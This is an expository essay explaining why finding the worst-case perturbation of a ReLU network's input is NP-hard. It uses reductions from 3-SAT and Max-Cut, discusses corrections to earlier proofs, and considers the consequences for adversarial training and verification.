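# Why finding the worst-case input perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and what that means for adversarial training

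## The problem: the worst input inside a box, and why training needs it

Adversarial training aims to keep small, deliberately chosen changes to an input from altering a neural network's answer. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it does well on a set of examples, but the network can still fail on inputs extremely close to those examples. An adversary can often make an image classifier name the wrong object by shifting the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. For each training example, adversarial training searches a small region around the example for the worst input, then adjusts the weights to do well on that input.

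Training therefore involves a search problem inside a fitting problem, and for a very common kind of network the search is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that an algorithm that always solved it quickly could also quickly solve a huge family of scheduling, routing and logic problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Explaining why the search is hard requires defining the network, what the adversary may do, and what counts as the worst input.

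### The network, the perturbation set and the loss

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. In Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, a layer consists of a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function g, and it turns an input vector x into g(Ax + b); the output of one layer is the input of the next. In a ReLU network every layer uses either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), applied to each coordinate separately. One of Bollig's small examples computes the larger of two numbers with three such units:

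max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Bollig also requires the weights to be rational numbers. This matters because we can only say how long an algorithm takes on a network if we can write the network down. A classifier has one output, or score, per class, and picks the class with the highest score.

The perturbation set B(x, ε) contains the inputs that the adversary may substitute for a clean input x. It is usually the set of all x′ within distance ε of x in some norm. In the maximum norm, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate, this set is a box because each coordinate can move by up to ε independently of the others. In the Euclidean norm, it is a ball, so the more one coordinate moves, the less the others can. If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, the maximum-norm set is still a box, though its sides may differ in length.

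As for the loss, the standard choice in classification is cross-entropy. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one, so that they read as probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct class y. Write loss(θ, x, y) for its value when the network has weights θ. Adversarial training on n examples then solves

minimise over θ the average over i of [ max over x′ in B(xᵢ, ε) of loss(θ, x′, yᵢ) ].

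In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues put the method in this form and trace such min-max problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They call the bracketed part the inner maximisation and the choice of θ the outer minimisation. The inner maximisation is the adversary's problem, with the weights held fixed.

The formulation is attractive because a small enough maximum loss comes with a guarantee. With two classes, a cross-entropy below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct class has the higher score. If the maximum over the whole box is below log 2, every input in the box gets the correct label, and no attack confined to the box can succeed. This guarantee depends on having the true maximum. If a search finds no loss above 0.3, another input in the box may still have a loss of 3, so training that relies on the search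 minimises a quantity that may be lower than the true maximum.

Training also has to find the maximum many times. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so training must solve 60,000 inner problems in one pass, or six million over a hundred passes. Earlier solutions are of limited use because each weight update changes the function to maximise.

With two classes, the inner problem can be stated without exponentials or logarithms. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−m)), which decreases as m grows, so the input with the highest loss is the one that maximises −m, the wrong class's lead over the correct one. This lead is a difference of two scores, which one more linear layer can compute. The inner maximisation is therefore the problem of finding the maximum value of a single-output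 ReLU network f over a box.

With k classes, the reduction only bounds the worst loss. Let M be the largest lead that any wrong class has over the correct class anywhere in the box. Finding M takes k − 1 maximisations of the same kind, one for each wrong class. The worst loss lies between log(1 + e^M) and log(1 + (k − 1)e^M), and some input in the box puts a wrong class strictly ahead exactly when M is positive.

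### A linear classifier has a formula for its worst case

Without hidden layers the problem is easy. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the score be w·x + b, so that the margin is y(w·x + b). A perturbation d changes the margin by y(w·d). Inside a box each coordinate contributes its own term to this sum and the terms do not interact, so the adversary moves every coordinate by the full ε, in whichever direction hurts. The damage is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). For a general norm, the largest value of w·d over all d of length at most 1 has a name, the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, and

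worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*.

*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) lists the pairs that matter in practice: the dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. For w = (2, −1, 3) and ε = 0.1, the margin falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6 in the box and by 0.1 × √14, or about 0.37, in the Euclidean ball.

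The worst perturbation of a linear classifier's input is easy to compute, but it can still cause many errors. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that if the weights have average size m and the input has n coordinates, the worst change in the score is εmn, which grows with n even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier with the two-class loss above, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, shifting each pixel by ε = 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

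The formula removes the inner problem from training altogether. Substituting it into the loss leaves an ordinary minimisation, over w and b, of the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖* − y(w·x + b))).

This function is convex, so any local minimum is a global one. For the box, it resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of |w₁| + … + |wₙ| to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty here is inside the logarithm, so it fades on examples that the model already classifies with a large margin. Ribeiro and colleagues built special solvers for such problems. On a regression task with the whole-genome data of 504 wheat lines, their solver converged in under five minutes, while a general-purpose convex solver had not converged after a day. Linear adversarial training can therefore be slow with the wrong software, but the inner problem is not an obstacle.

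### What changes with ReLUs

A ReLU is off when its input is negative and on when its input is positive. If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a single linear function, because each unit that is on passes its input through unchanged and each unit that is off outputs zero. Each unit's condition is a linear inequality, so the inputs that produce this on/off pattern form a region with flat sides. Maximizing a linear function over such a region is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

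Each region is therefore easy on its own, like the linear classifier, but nobody knows beforehand which region contains the best input. A network with h hidden units has up to 2^h on/off patterns, and the slope in one region is a poor guide to the others. For an example with a single input, let f(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(30x − 27), with clean input 0 and ε = 1. Small steps to the left raise f, and small steps to the right leave it at zero, so following the slope leads to x = −1, where f = 1. The maximum is 3, at x = 1, because f stays at zero from x = 0 to x = 0.9 and then climbs steeply. A plot would show the maximum in one dimension, but the number of places to look grows very fast with the number of inputs.

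A slightly larger network shows this growth and still allows an exact answer by hand. Arrange seven inputs x₁, …, x₇ in a ring, so that each has two neighbours and x₇ is next to x₁. For each of the seven neighbouring pairs (i, j) put in two ReLUs, and add everything up:

f(x) = sum over the 7 pairs of [ ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) ].

Each bracket is |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so f measures how much neighbours differ. This network, which we call the seven-cycle network, has 7 inputs and one hidden layer of 14 ReLUs, and every weight is 0, 1 or −1. The clean input is (½, …, ½) and ε = ½ in the maximum norm, so the perturbation set is the unit box, where every coordinate is between 0 and 1. At the clean input, f = 0.

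The 14 units could in principle have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 on/off patterns. Except at ties, however, exactly one unit of each pair is on, which leaves 2⁷ = 128 patterns. Two of these are impossible because the inputs cannot keep increasing, or keep decreasing, all the way round a ring. The remaining 126 patterns correspond to regions that all meet at the clean input, each with its own linear function. An adversary who starts there has 126 directions of ascent to choose from, and local information does not show which ones lead to the worst input.

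f is convex because it is a sum of absolute values of linear functions, and a convex function on a box always reaches its maximum at a corner. If we vary one coordinate of an input and hold the rest fixed, f is convex along that line segment and so is highest at one of its ends. We can therefore move that coordinate to 0 or 1 without lowering f. Doing this for each coordinate in turn takes us to a corner where f is at least as large as it was at the starting point. So we only need to check the 2⁷ = 128 corners, where every coordinate is 0 or 1 and f counts the neighbouring pairs with different values.

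| Value of f | Corners with that value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 42 |
| 4 | 70 |
| 6 | 14 |

f reaches its maximum of 6 at the corner (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose that f is the score of the wrong class and that the correct class has a constant score of 5. The clean input has a loss of log(1 + e^(−5)), which is below 0.01. The worst input in the box has a loss of log(1 + e), about 1.31, and the classifier gets it wrong.

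A computer can check 128 corners almost instantly, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the same check would require 2^784 corners, or roughly 10^236. Trained networks are also seldom convex in their inputs, so the worst input may not be at a corner.

### P, NP and coNP

A problem can have many candidates and still be easy. In the seven-cycle network, going once round the ring ends at the starting value, so the number of changes must be even, and with seven inputs it is at most 6. The same argument works for a ring with a million inputs. A claim of hardness therefore has to cover every method, and it can be stated precisely using complexity theory.

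Complexity theory deals mostly with yes/no questions and measures time against the length n of the written input. P is the class of questions that some algorithm always answers in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. "Does this network output at least 4 on this particular input?" is in P, because evaluating the network answers it. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate is laborious. The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but k variables have 2ᵏ possible assignments. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP and in coNP. Most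 computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved either.

A reduction is a fast translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the answers. If satisfiability reduces to a question about networks, then a fast algorithm for the network question gives a fast algorithm for satisfiability, because we can translate the formula and run the network algorithm on the result. A reduction in the opposite direction would only show that the network question is no harder than satisfiability. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so we can prove another problem NP-hard by reducing satisfiability to it.

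Searching for a worst input can mean three different tasks, which papers on robustness do not always distinguish. Optimisation means finding the worst input or its value, which is 6 for the seven-cycle network. The threshold problem is to decide whether some input in the box reaches a given value b. For b = 6 the answer is yes, and the corner (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) is a certificate that anyone can check with a few subtractions. The threshold problem is in NP because every "yes" has a short certificate like this. Verification means proving that f stays below b everywhere in the box. This is true for b = 7, but no single input shows it, so the proof took the parity argument or a check of all 128 corners. Verification is in coNP because, when the claim is false, an input that reaches b is a short certificate of that.

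Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, note that one call to an optimiser answers the threshold question, because the maximum it computes can be compared with b. Optimisation is therefore at least as hard as the threshold question. Conversely, a few threshold questions can determine the maximum. On the seven-cycle network, the maximum must be a whole number from 0 to 7, and three questions are enough to show that it is 6: whether it is at least 4 (yes), at least 6 (yes) and at least 7 (no).

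Sinha and colleagues use the link to show that maximising the loss over a box is NP-hard for feedforward ReLU networks. They credit this result essentially to Katz and colleagues' 2017 paper on verifying such networks, which translates logical formulas into networks. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove the version closest to practice. Deciding whether a ReLU classifier changes its answer anywhere within maximum-norm distance ε of an input is NP-complete. Deciding that it never does is coNP-complete, so verification is as hard as any problem in coNP.

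The claim that the threshold question is in NP needs more support, because the certificate is an input with real coordinates, and a real number can have infinitely many digits, which no algorithm could read. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) raises this objection while studying whether some input from a given set leads to an output in another. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), directly proves the polynomial bound on the certificate's length that an earlier argument had lacked. The linear regions suggest why such a bound exists. For a fixed on/off pattern, the best input solves a linear program with rational coefficients, and any such program that has a solution has one that can be written with polynomially many digits. Marro and Lombardi avoid the issue by allowing only inputs of fixed size and precision, such as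 ordinary image files or 32-bit numbers.

The difference between NP and coNP matters in practice when judging a claim of robustness. Someone who claims that a network fails near some input can prove it by providing the bad input, which takes one evaluation to check. There is generally no comparable proof that the network never fails there. Unless NP equals coNP, no fixed system of quickly checkable proofs can guarantee every robust network a proof whose length is polynomial in the network's size.

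## Proving hardness: from a logical formula to a network

A reduction from satisfiability to the threshold problem has to turn any logical formula into a ReLU network, a box and a number b, so that the network's output reaches b somewhere in the box exactly when some assignment of true and false makes the formula true. In the standard form used here, a literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and a formula joins its clauses with "and". An assignment satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is called 3-SAT. It is NP-complete, like satisfiability in general, because a quick procedure can rewrite any formula in this form, using some extra variables, without changing whether it can be satisfied.

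We can give the network one input per variable and read 1 as true and 0 as false. To check a clause, the network adds its three literal values, x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. The sum is at least 1 if any literal is true and 0 if none is. But the box also contains every input between 0 and 1, and these fractional inputs don't represent assignments. With every input at ½, the literal values of each clause add up to 1½, so a network that only checked clauses would accept this point for any formula, even an unsatisfiable one. Most of the proof's work is in handling fractional inputs, which also caused most of the problems in its history.

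### A network with one hidden layer

Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange deal with both tasks in a single hidden layer in Theorem 4.1 of *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

N(x) = sum over variables i of [ ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½) ] − sum over clauses j of ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)),

where sⱼ(x) is the sum of the three literal values of clause j. The box is [0, 1]ⁿ and the threshold is n/2.

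The two ReLUs for a variable add up to |xᵢ − ½|, which is ½ when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and smaller in between. This sum acts as a reward for values close to 0 or 1. The ReLU for a clause acts as a penalty. At a corner of the box, it is 1 if the clause has no true literal and 0 otherwise. The output N is the total reward minus the total penalty.

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. At the corresponding corner, every reward is ½ and every penalty is 0, so N = n/2. Conversely, suppose N = n/2 at some point x of the box. The rewards add up to at most n/2 and the penalties are never negative, so the rewards must add up to exactly n/2 and every penalty must be 0. The rewards reach n/2 only if every coordinate is 0 or 1, so x is an assignment. Since every penalty is 0, every clause has a true literal under this assignment. The maximum of N over the box is therefore n/2 exactly when the formula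 is satisfiable.

Writing the network down takes polynomial time, because it has 2n + m hidden units, every weight is 0, 1 or −1, and every bias is ½, −½ or a whole number between −2 and 1. An algorithm that found the maximum of any such network in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

Sälzer and Lange illustrate their constructions with the formula

(X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ X₂) ∧ (¬X₀ ∨ X₁ ∨ ¬X₂) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃),

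where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It has four variables and three clauses, so the network has 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs, and the threshold is 2. The table gives the penalty units and their values at three inputs.

| Part of the network | At (0, 1, 1, 0) | At (1, 0, 1, 0) | At (½, ½, ½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First clause: ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
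| Second clause: ReLU(x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third clause: ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The input (0, 1, 1, 0) reaches the threshold, so the assignment with X₁ and X₂ true and the other two false satisfies the formula. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) violates the second clause and reaches only 1. Of the 16 corners, 10 reach the value 2 and the other 6 violate one clause each. The midpoint receives no penalty but also no reward, which is how the network prevents fractional inputs from passing as satisfying assignments.

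If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network's maximum is at most n/2 − 1, provided that the three literals of each clause belong to different variables, which we can assume. This gap matters because if the maximum could come within a billionth of the threshold n/2, the proof would only apply to extremely precise solvers. To prove the bound, take any x in the box and round each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let dᵢ be the distance that coordinate i moves. The rewards at x add up to n/2 minus the sum of all the dᵢ. The rounded point is an assignment, so it violates some clause, and all three literals of that clause are 0 there. Moving back to x raises the sum of those literals by at most the sum of their variables' distances, so the penalty at x is at least 1 minus these three distances. When we subtract the penalty from the rewards, the three distances cancel, so N(x) is at most n/2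 − 1 minus the distances of the remaining variables, and hence at most n/2 − 1.

The smallest unsatisfiable example has three variables and eight clauses, one for each way of negating none, some or all of the variables. Each of the eight assignments violates exactly one clause. The corresponding network has 14 ReLUs, and its maximum over the box is ½, below the threshold of 1½.

Below the threshold, N is not a reliable count of violated clauses. If we list each of the eight clauses twice, every corner violates two of the sixteen and has N = −½. The point (½, ½, 1) has only one decisive coordinate, but its literal values add up to at least 1 in every clause, so it incurs no penalty and has N = ½. The worst input is therefore not at a corner. This can happen because the penalty units enter with a minus sign, so N is not convex.

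### A shorter proof from Max-Cut

Hardness does not depend on this lack of convexity. In the Max-Cut problem we divide the nodes of a graph into two groups and count the edges that run from one group to the other. It is NP-complete to decide whether some division cuts at least k edges. Give the network one input per node and two ReLUs per edge:

f(x) = sum over edges (i, j) of [ ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) ].

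Each bracket equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so f is convex and reaches its maximum over [0, 1]ⁿ at a corner. At a corner, every node has the value 0 or 1, which splits the nodes into two groups, and f counts the edges between the groups. The maximum of f over the box is therefore the size of the largest cut, and f is at least k somewhere in the box exactly when the graph has a cut of size at least k.

For the complete graph on four nodes, which has six edges, the network has 12 ReLUs. Separating one node from the other three cuts three edges and separating two from two cuts four, so the network's maximum output is 4, reached at inputs such as (0, 0, 1, 1). The maximum is easy to find when the graph is a ring, as in the seven-cycle network, but nobody knows a fast method that works for all graphs.

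The Max-Cut network has no biases, and every output weight is 1. Even though we know that a worst input lies at a corner, finding the right corner is still NP-hard. The network also corresponds more closely to its original problem than the 3-SAT network does, because every value of f at a corner is the size of a cut, whereas the value of N has a guaranteed meaning only at its threshold.

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) also connect graphs to networks. They build a layer with one ReLU for each arrow of a directed graph, where each ReLU takes the difference of two inputs. They use this construction to show that deciding whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same output, is coNP-complete. This problem is about pairs of inputs rather than a worst input, but the difficulty again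 comes from the many ways of dividing a graph.

### Any centre and any ε

Both proofs use the unit box, which in the notation of adversarial training means a clean input of (½, …, ½) and ε = ½. This adversary can move every pixel from mid-grey to black or white, so it is far stronger than the ones that interest practitioners. However, a change of scale shows that the problem remains hard for small ε.

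Let the clean input be any point c and let ε be any positive rational number. Replace each input of the network by

uᵢ = (xᵢ − cᵢ + ε) / (2ε).

As xᵢ runs from cᵢ − ε to cᵢ + ε, uᵢ runs from 0 to 1. The substitution is linear, so we can build it into the first layer by dividing the weights by 2ε and adjusting the biases to match. The new network takes the same values on the small box as the old one did on the unit box. For c = (½, …, ½) and ε = 0.1, we get uᵢ = 5xᵢ − 2, and the first penalty unit of the example becomes ReLU(7 − 5x₀ − 5x₁ − 5x₂). At x₀ = x₁ = x₂ = 0.4, where all three literals are false, it equals 1, as in the original network.

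Rescaling makes the weights grow like 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, they are 50 times as large as before. The proof still works because the number of digits needed to write 1/ε grows only with its logarithm, so the translation remains fast. However, the rescaled network is steep, since its output has to change by at least one unit within a distance of about ε.

We can also keep the weights small and accept smaller outputs instead. Since ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a, multiplying the rescaled network by 2ε undoes the growth and gives

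sum over i of |xᵢ − cᵢ| − sum over clauses j of ReLU(−ε − tⱼ(x)),

where tⱼ(x) adds up xᵢ − cᵢ for each plain variable of the clause and subtracts it for each negated one. All weights are again 0, 1 or −1. The threshold is now nε, and an unsatisfiable formula stays at or below (n − 2)ε. For the Max-Cut network the same idea is even simpler. Around a clean input whose coordinates are all equal, we need not change the network at all, and its maximum over the box is 2ε times the largest cut.

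A small ε therefore requires large weights or leaves only a small difference between "yes" and "no" instances, here 2ε. Neither makes the problem easier for a solver that computes exactly. Froese and colleagues state that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, verification is coNP-hard for every set of allowed inputs that contains an open set, however small or oddly shaped. They infer that the difficulty lies in the ReLU layer rather than in the input set. Theorem 4.1 had already shown that one hidden layer and one output are enough, so their result adds the wider choice of input sets.

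### The first proof and its repairs

The result is older than the short proofs above. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver for questions about ReLU networks and tested it on networks with 300 ReLUs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They argued in an appendix that the problem it solves is NP-complete. That is correct, but their arguments for membership in NP and for NP-hardness both had gaps.

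Their problem is broader than finding a maximum. They allow a list of linear constraints on the inputs and on any number of outputs, and they ask whether some input meets all of them. For a clause with literal values q₁, q₂ and q₃, their network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one of the literals is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up these results, and a constraint requires the sum to equal the number of clauses. If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, this would be a complete proof. Linear constraints cannot express "0 or 1", however, so Katz and colleagues tried to force every input close to one of the two values. They chose a small number, which we call δ to keep it apart from the perturbation size, added for each input x the quantity

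ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ)

as a further output, and required it to lie between 0 and δ. They relaxed the requirement on the sum slightly to allow for inputs that are only nearly 0 or 1. According to their proof, the constraint on the extra output holds only if x is at most δ or at least 1 − δ.

Sälzer and Lange tried x = 2δ. If δ is small, both ReLUs are then off and the quantity is 0, which is allowed. They add that for any δ up to ½, every x between 0 and 1 passes the test, so the constraint excludes none of these values. This is a serious problem for the proof as printed, because setting every input to ½ becomes a solution for every formula. Every clause unit then gives 1, the sum equals the number of clauses, and the extra outputs are all 0. The construction would therefore classify even the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses as satisfiable.

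There are two repairs. Katz and colleagues made one themselves in an extended version of their article, where they require the extra output to lie between δ/2 and δ. A value of 0 no longer passes, so x must be at most δ/2 or at least 1 − δ/2, and the rest of the argument goes through with slightly different numbers. Sälzer and Lange made the other by replacing the quantity with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

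and requiring it to be exactly 0. Since it equals |x − ½| − ½, it vanishes only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the inputs are exactly true or false and no tolerance is necessary.

With either repair, the network still has one extra output per variable, each with its own constraint, whereas an adversary maximises a single number, the loss. Theorem 4.1 resolves this mismatch by moving |x − ½| from the constraints into the output, where it becomes the reward term of N. Sälzer and Lange stated the theorem with the condition that the output equals n/2. Since N never exceeds n/2 in the box, this is the same as asking whether its maximum reaches n/2.

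Like the proof by Katz and colleagues, a proof by Ruan and colleagues has trouble with real-valued inputs, and Sälzer and Lange criticise it too. It uses the signs of numbers to represent truth values, but addition can change those signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. A real-valued solution therefore need not correspond to any assignment of truth values. Sälzer and Lange nevertheless saw no reason to doubt the claim of NP-completeness.

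### A certificate made of on/off patterns

The other gap was in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the certificate without bounding its number of digits. Their extended article repaired the gadget but, as Sälzer and Lange note, did not fix this gap.

Sälzer and Lange avoid the difficulty by choosing another certificate: a single bit for each ReLU, which records whether the unit is on or off. A network with h hidden units needs h bits, so the certificate is short by construction. Checking it works as follows:

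1. Introduce a variable for every input and for the output of every unit.
2. For a unit that the certificate marks as on, require that its weighted input is at least 0 and that its output equals that weighted input.
3. For a unit marked as off, require that its weighted input is at most 0 and that its output is 0.
4. Add the constraints that describe the box and the requirement that the network's output is at least b.

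All these conditions are linear, so they form a linear program, and a standard algorithm decides in polynomial time whether it has a solution. If some input in the box reaches b, the linear program for that input's on/off pattern has a solution. Conversely, any solution of the linear program contains an input that reaches b, because the conditions reproduce the network's computation unit by unit. A unit whose input is exactly 0 can count as either on or off, since ReLU outputs 0 in both cases.

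For the example formula, take the pattern that belongs to (0, 1, 1, 0). In this pattern the units ReLU(½ − x₀), ReLU(x₁ − ½), ReLU(x₂ − ½) and ReLU(½ − x₃) are on and the other seven are off. The output is then simply

x₁ + x₂ − x₀ − x₃.

The linear program requires this value to be at least 2 and all four variables to be between 0 and 1. The only solution is x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₀ = x₃ = 0, so someone with the 11 bits can recover the input without searching.

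The first version of the article contained only this argument, and Sälzer and Lange stressed that inputs are not suitable certificates without a bound on their length. The journal version proves such a bound as a corollary: the linear program above has rational coefficients and therefore a solution with polynomially many digits. Katz and colleagues had therefore chosen a valid certificate, but the justification came five years later. The journal version also extends the argument from ReLU to every activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, where the certificate records which piece each unit operates on.

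The same reasoning gives an algorithm. If a network has h ReLUs, we can try all 2^h patterns and solve a linear program for each. This is infeasible for h = 300, but if h stays below a fixed bound while the number of inputs grows, 2^h is bounded by a constant and the total time is polynomial. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the problem is hard because of the number of ReLUs. Without ReLUs, the network would be linear, and a formula would give its maximum over a box.

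### What "there exists θ" has to mean

Adversarial training papers often cite the hardness result as Sinha and colleagues state it. Their Lemma 2 is about a ReLU network with weights θ and a box of allowed perturbations u, with v ≤ u ≤ w in every coordinate. They assume that maximising the loss at z + u over this box is an NPO problem, by which they mean an optimisation problem where the dimension of a solution grows at most polynomially and fast algorithms can check whether u is in the box and evaluate the loss. They conclude that "there exists θ such that this optimization problem is also NP-hard."

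The lemma has to refer to a family of networks, with more inputs and more ReLUs as the formulas grow, because NP-hardness is a property of an infinite collection of instances whose size has no limit. The 3-SAT proof provides such a family, with one network N for each formula. Taken literally, the lemma is about a particular θ, which describes one network with a fixed number of ReLUs, and it cannot be right unless P = NP. If the clean input and the box are also fixed, the problem has a single answer, and a program that prints this answer solves it. If the clean input and the box vary, the number of on/off patterns stays constant, so trying all of them takes polynomial time.

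One might then object that training never involves a new network for every question. Within one training step the weights are the same for all examples, and only the clean input changes. The family can meet this objection if the formula moves out of the weights and into the clean input. Take the variables x₁, …, xₙ as before, list every clause that one can form from them, and add one more input rⱼ for each clause on the list. The network computes

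sum over i of |xᵢ − ½| − sum over all possible clauses j of ReLU(rⱼ − sⱼ(x)).

Let ε = ½ and let each xᵢ have the clean value ½. If clause j occurs in the formula, let rⱼ have the clean value 1½, so that it ranges from 1 to 2. Otherwise, let rⱼ have the clean value ½, so that it ranges from 0 to 1. Raising rⱼ can only increase a penalty, so the adversary can set it to its lowest value. A clause in the formula then contributes the usual penalty ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)), and a clause outside it contributes ReLU(−sⱼ(x)), which is always 0. The maximum is n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

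For n variables there are 4n(n − 1)(n − 2)/3 possible clauses, which is polynomial in n. With three variables, the network has 11 inputs and 14 ReLUs and covers all 256 formulas built from the eight possible clauses. This gives about the strongest sensible reading of the lemma, with one network for each n. An algorithm that quickly finds the worst perturbation for all these networks and all their clean inputs would solve 3-SAT.

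The proof of Lemma 2 also has a weakness. Sinha and colleagues turn the optimisation into a threshold question, then refer to Katz and colleagues for the reduction from 3-SAT, adding only that it works "by appropriate scaling" of θ, v and w. Scaling can move the box, but it does not merge the many constrained outputs of the 2017 construction into one loss or fix the faulty gadget. Theorem 4.1 supplies both missing steps. Sinha and colleagues' claim that the threshold question is in NP has the same gap as the 2017 proof, because they bound the number of coordinates but not the length of each. The on/off patterns close this gap for the output of a ReLU network. Cross-entropy contains exponentials and logarithms, so the threshold should be compared with the scores rather than the loss.

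With these corrections the lemma holds. Its loose wording does not affect the point Sinha and colleagues use it to make, which is that no fast method finds the worst perturbation in every ReLU network. But the lemma is not evidence that a particular trained network is hard to attack or verify.

### From the threshold to a classifier

In practice, the question is usually whether a classifier changes its answer. The network N becomes a two-class classifier if N(x) is the score of the wrong class and the correct class has the constant score n/2 − ½. At the clean input, which is the midpoint of the unit box, the literal values in every clause add up to 1½, so N is 0 and the input gets the correct label for any formula with three or more variables.

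If the formula is satisfiable, some corner has N = n/2, and the wrong class scores ½ higher than the correct class there. If it is unsatisfiable, N never exceeds n/2 − 1, and the correct class scores at least ½ higher everywhere in the box. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The constant is halfway between the two possible maxima of N so that no ties occur.

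The loss also separates satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones. The highest cross-entropy in the box is log(1 + e^(½)), about 0.97, for a satisfiable formula and at most log(1 + e^(−½)), about 0.47, for an unsatisfiable one. In the example with four variables, the correct class has the score 1½, the clean input has a loss of about 0.20, and the input (0, 1, 1, 0) raises the loss to about 0.97. An algorithm that always computed the inner maximum of the loss quickly, even with an error of up to 0.2, could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

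Marro and Lombardi's Theorem 3.1 gives the corresponding NP-completeness and coNP-completeness results for ReLU classifiers in general. They restrict inputs to a fixed size and precision, but the reduction above still works under that restriction. If the formula is satisfiable, the adversarial example is a corner with coordinates 0 and 1, which any such format can represent. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no input of any precision is adversarial.

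The reduction also shows how attacking a network differs from verifying it. An adversarial example for this classifier is a satisfying assignment, which anyone can check against the clauses. Proving that the classifier is robust means proving that the formula has no satisfying assignment. For the formula with eight clauses, that means ruling out eight assignments. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 assignments, and a verifier that was fast on every such network would have to rule them all out without checking each one.

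## Checking which networks the proof covers

A hardness proof covers a class of networks if the hard networks it builds belong to that class. You can check your own network by listing its number of hidden layers, its width (the largest number of units in a layer), the number of inputs d, the total number of ReLUs, the values the weights can take, the norm of the perturbation set and the activation function, then looking for a family of hard networks that fits the whole list. If there is one, then unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds the worst input for every network that fits the list.

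A single family of networks has to meet every restriction on the list, because two restrictions can together make the problem easy even if neither does alone. For example, the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and for deep networks with one input. But if a network has both one hidden layer and one input, its graph is a line with at most one bend per ReLU, so we can find the maximum by evaluating the network at every bend and at both ends of the interval.

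The table gives the answer for common restrictions when the perturbation set is a box and everything else is free.

| Restriction | Finding the worst input |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | NP-hard |
| Weights 0, 1 and −1 only | NP-hard |
| No negative weights | One evaluation |
| One input and width 4 | NP-hard |
| Width 1 | Two evaluations |
| k ReLUs in total | At most 2^k linear programs |
| Fixed d and fixed depth | Polynomial, with an exponent that grows with both |
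| Output convex in the input | NP-hard to maximise, one linear program to minimise |

### Shallow networks, simple weights and other norms

Both networks in the previous section have a single hidden layer, so the problem is NP-hard even for networks that shallow. The Max-Cut network also has no biases and uses only the weights 0, 1 and −1. Sälzer and Lange prove a similar result for networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

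The proof requires negative weights because the Max-Cut network uses the weight −1 to compare two inputs. If no weight is negative, raising an input can never lower the output of any unit, so the worst input in a box is the corner where every coordinate is at its upper limit.

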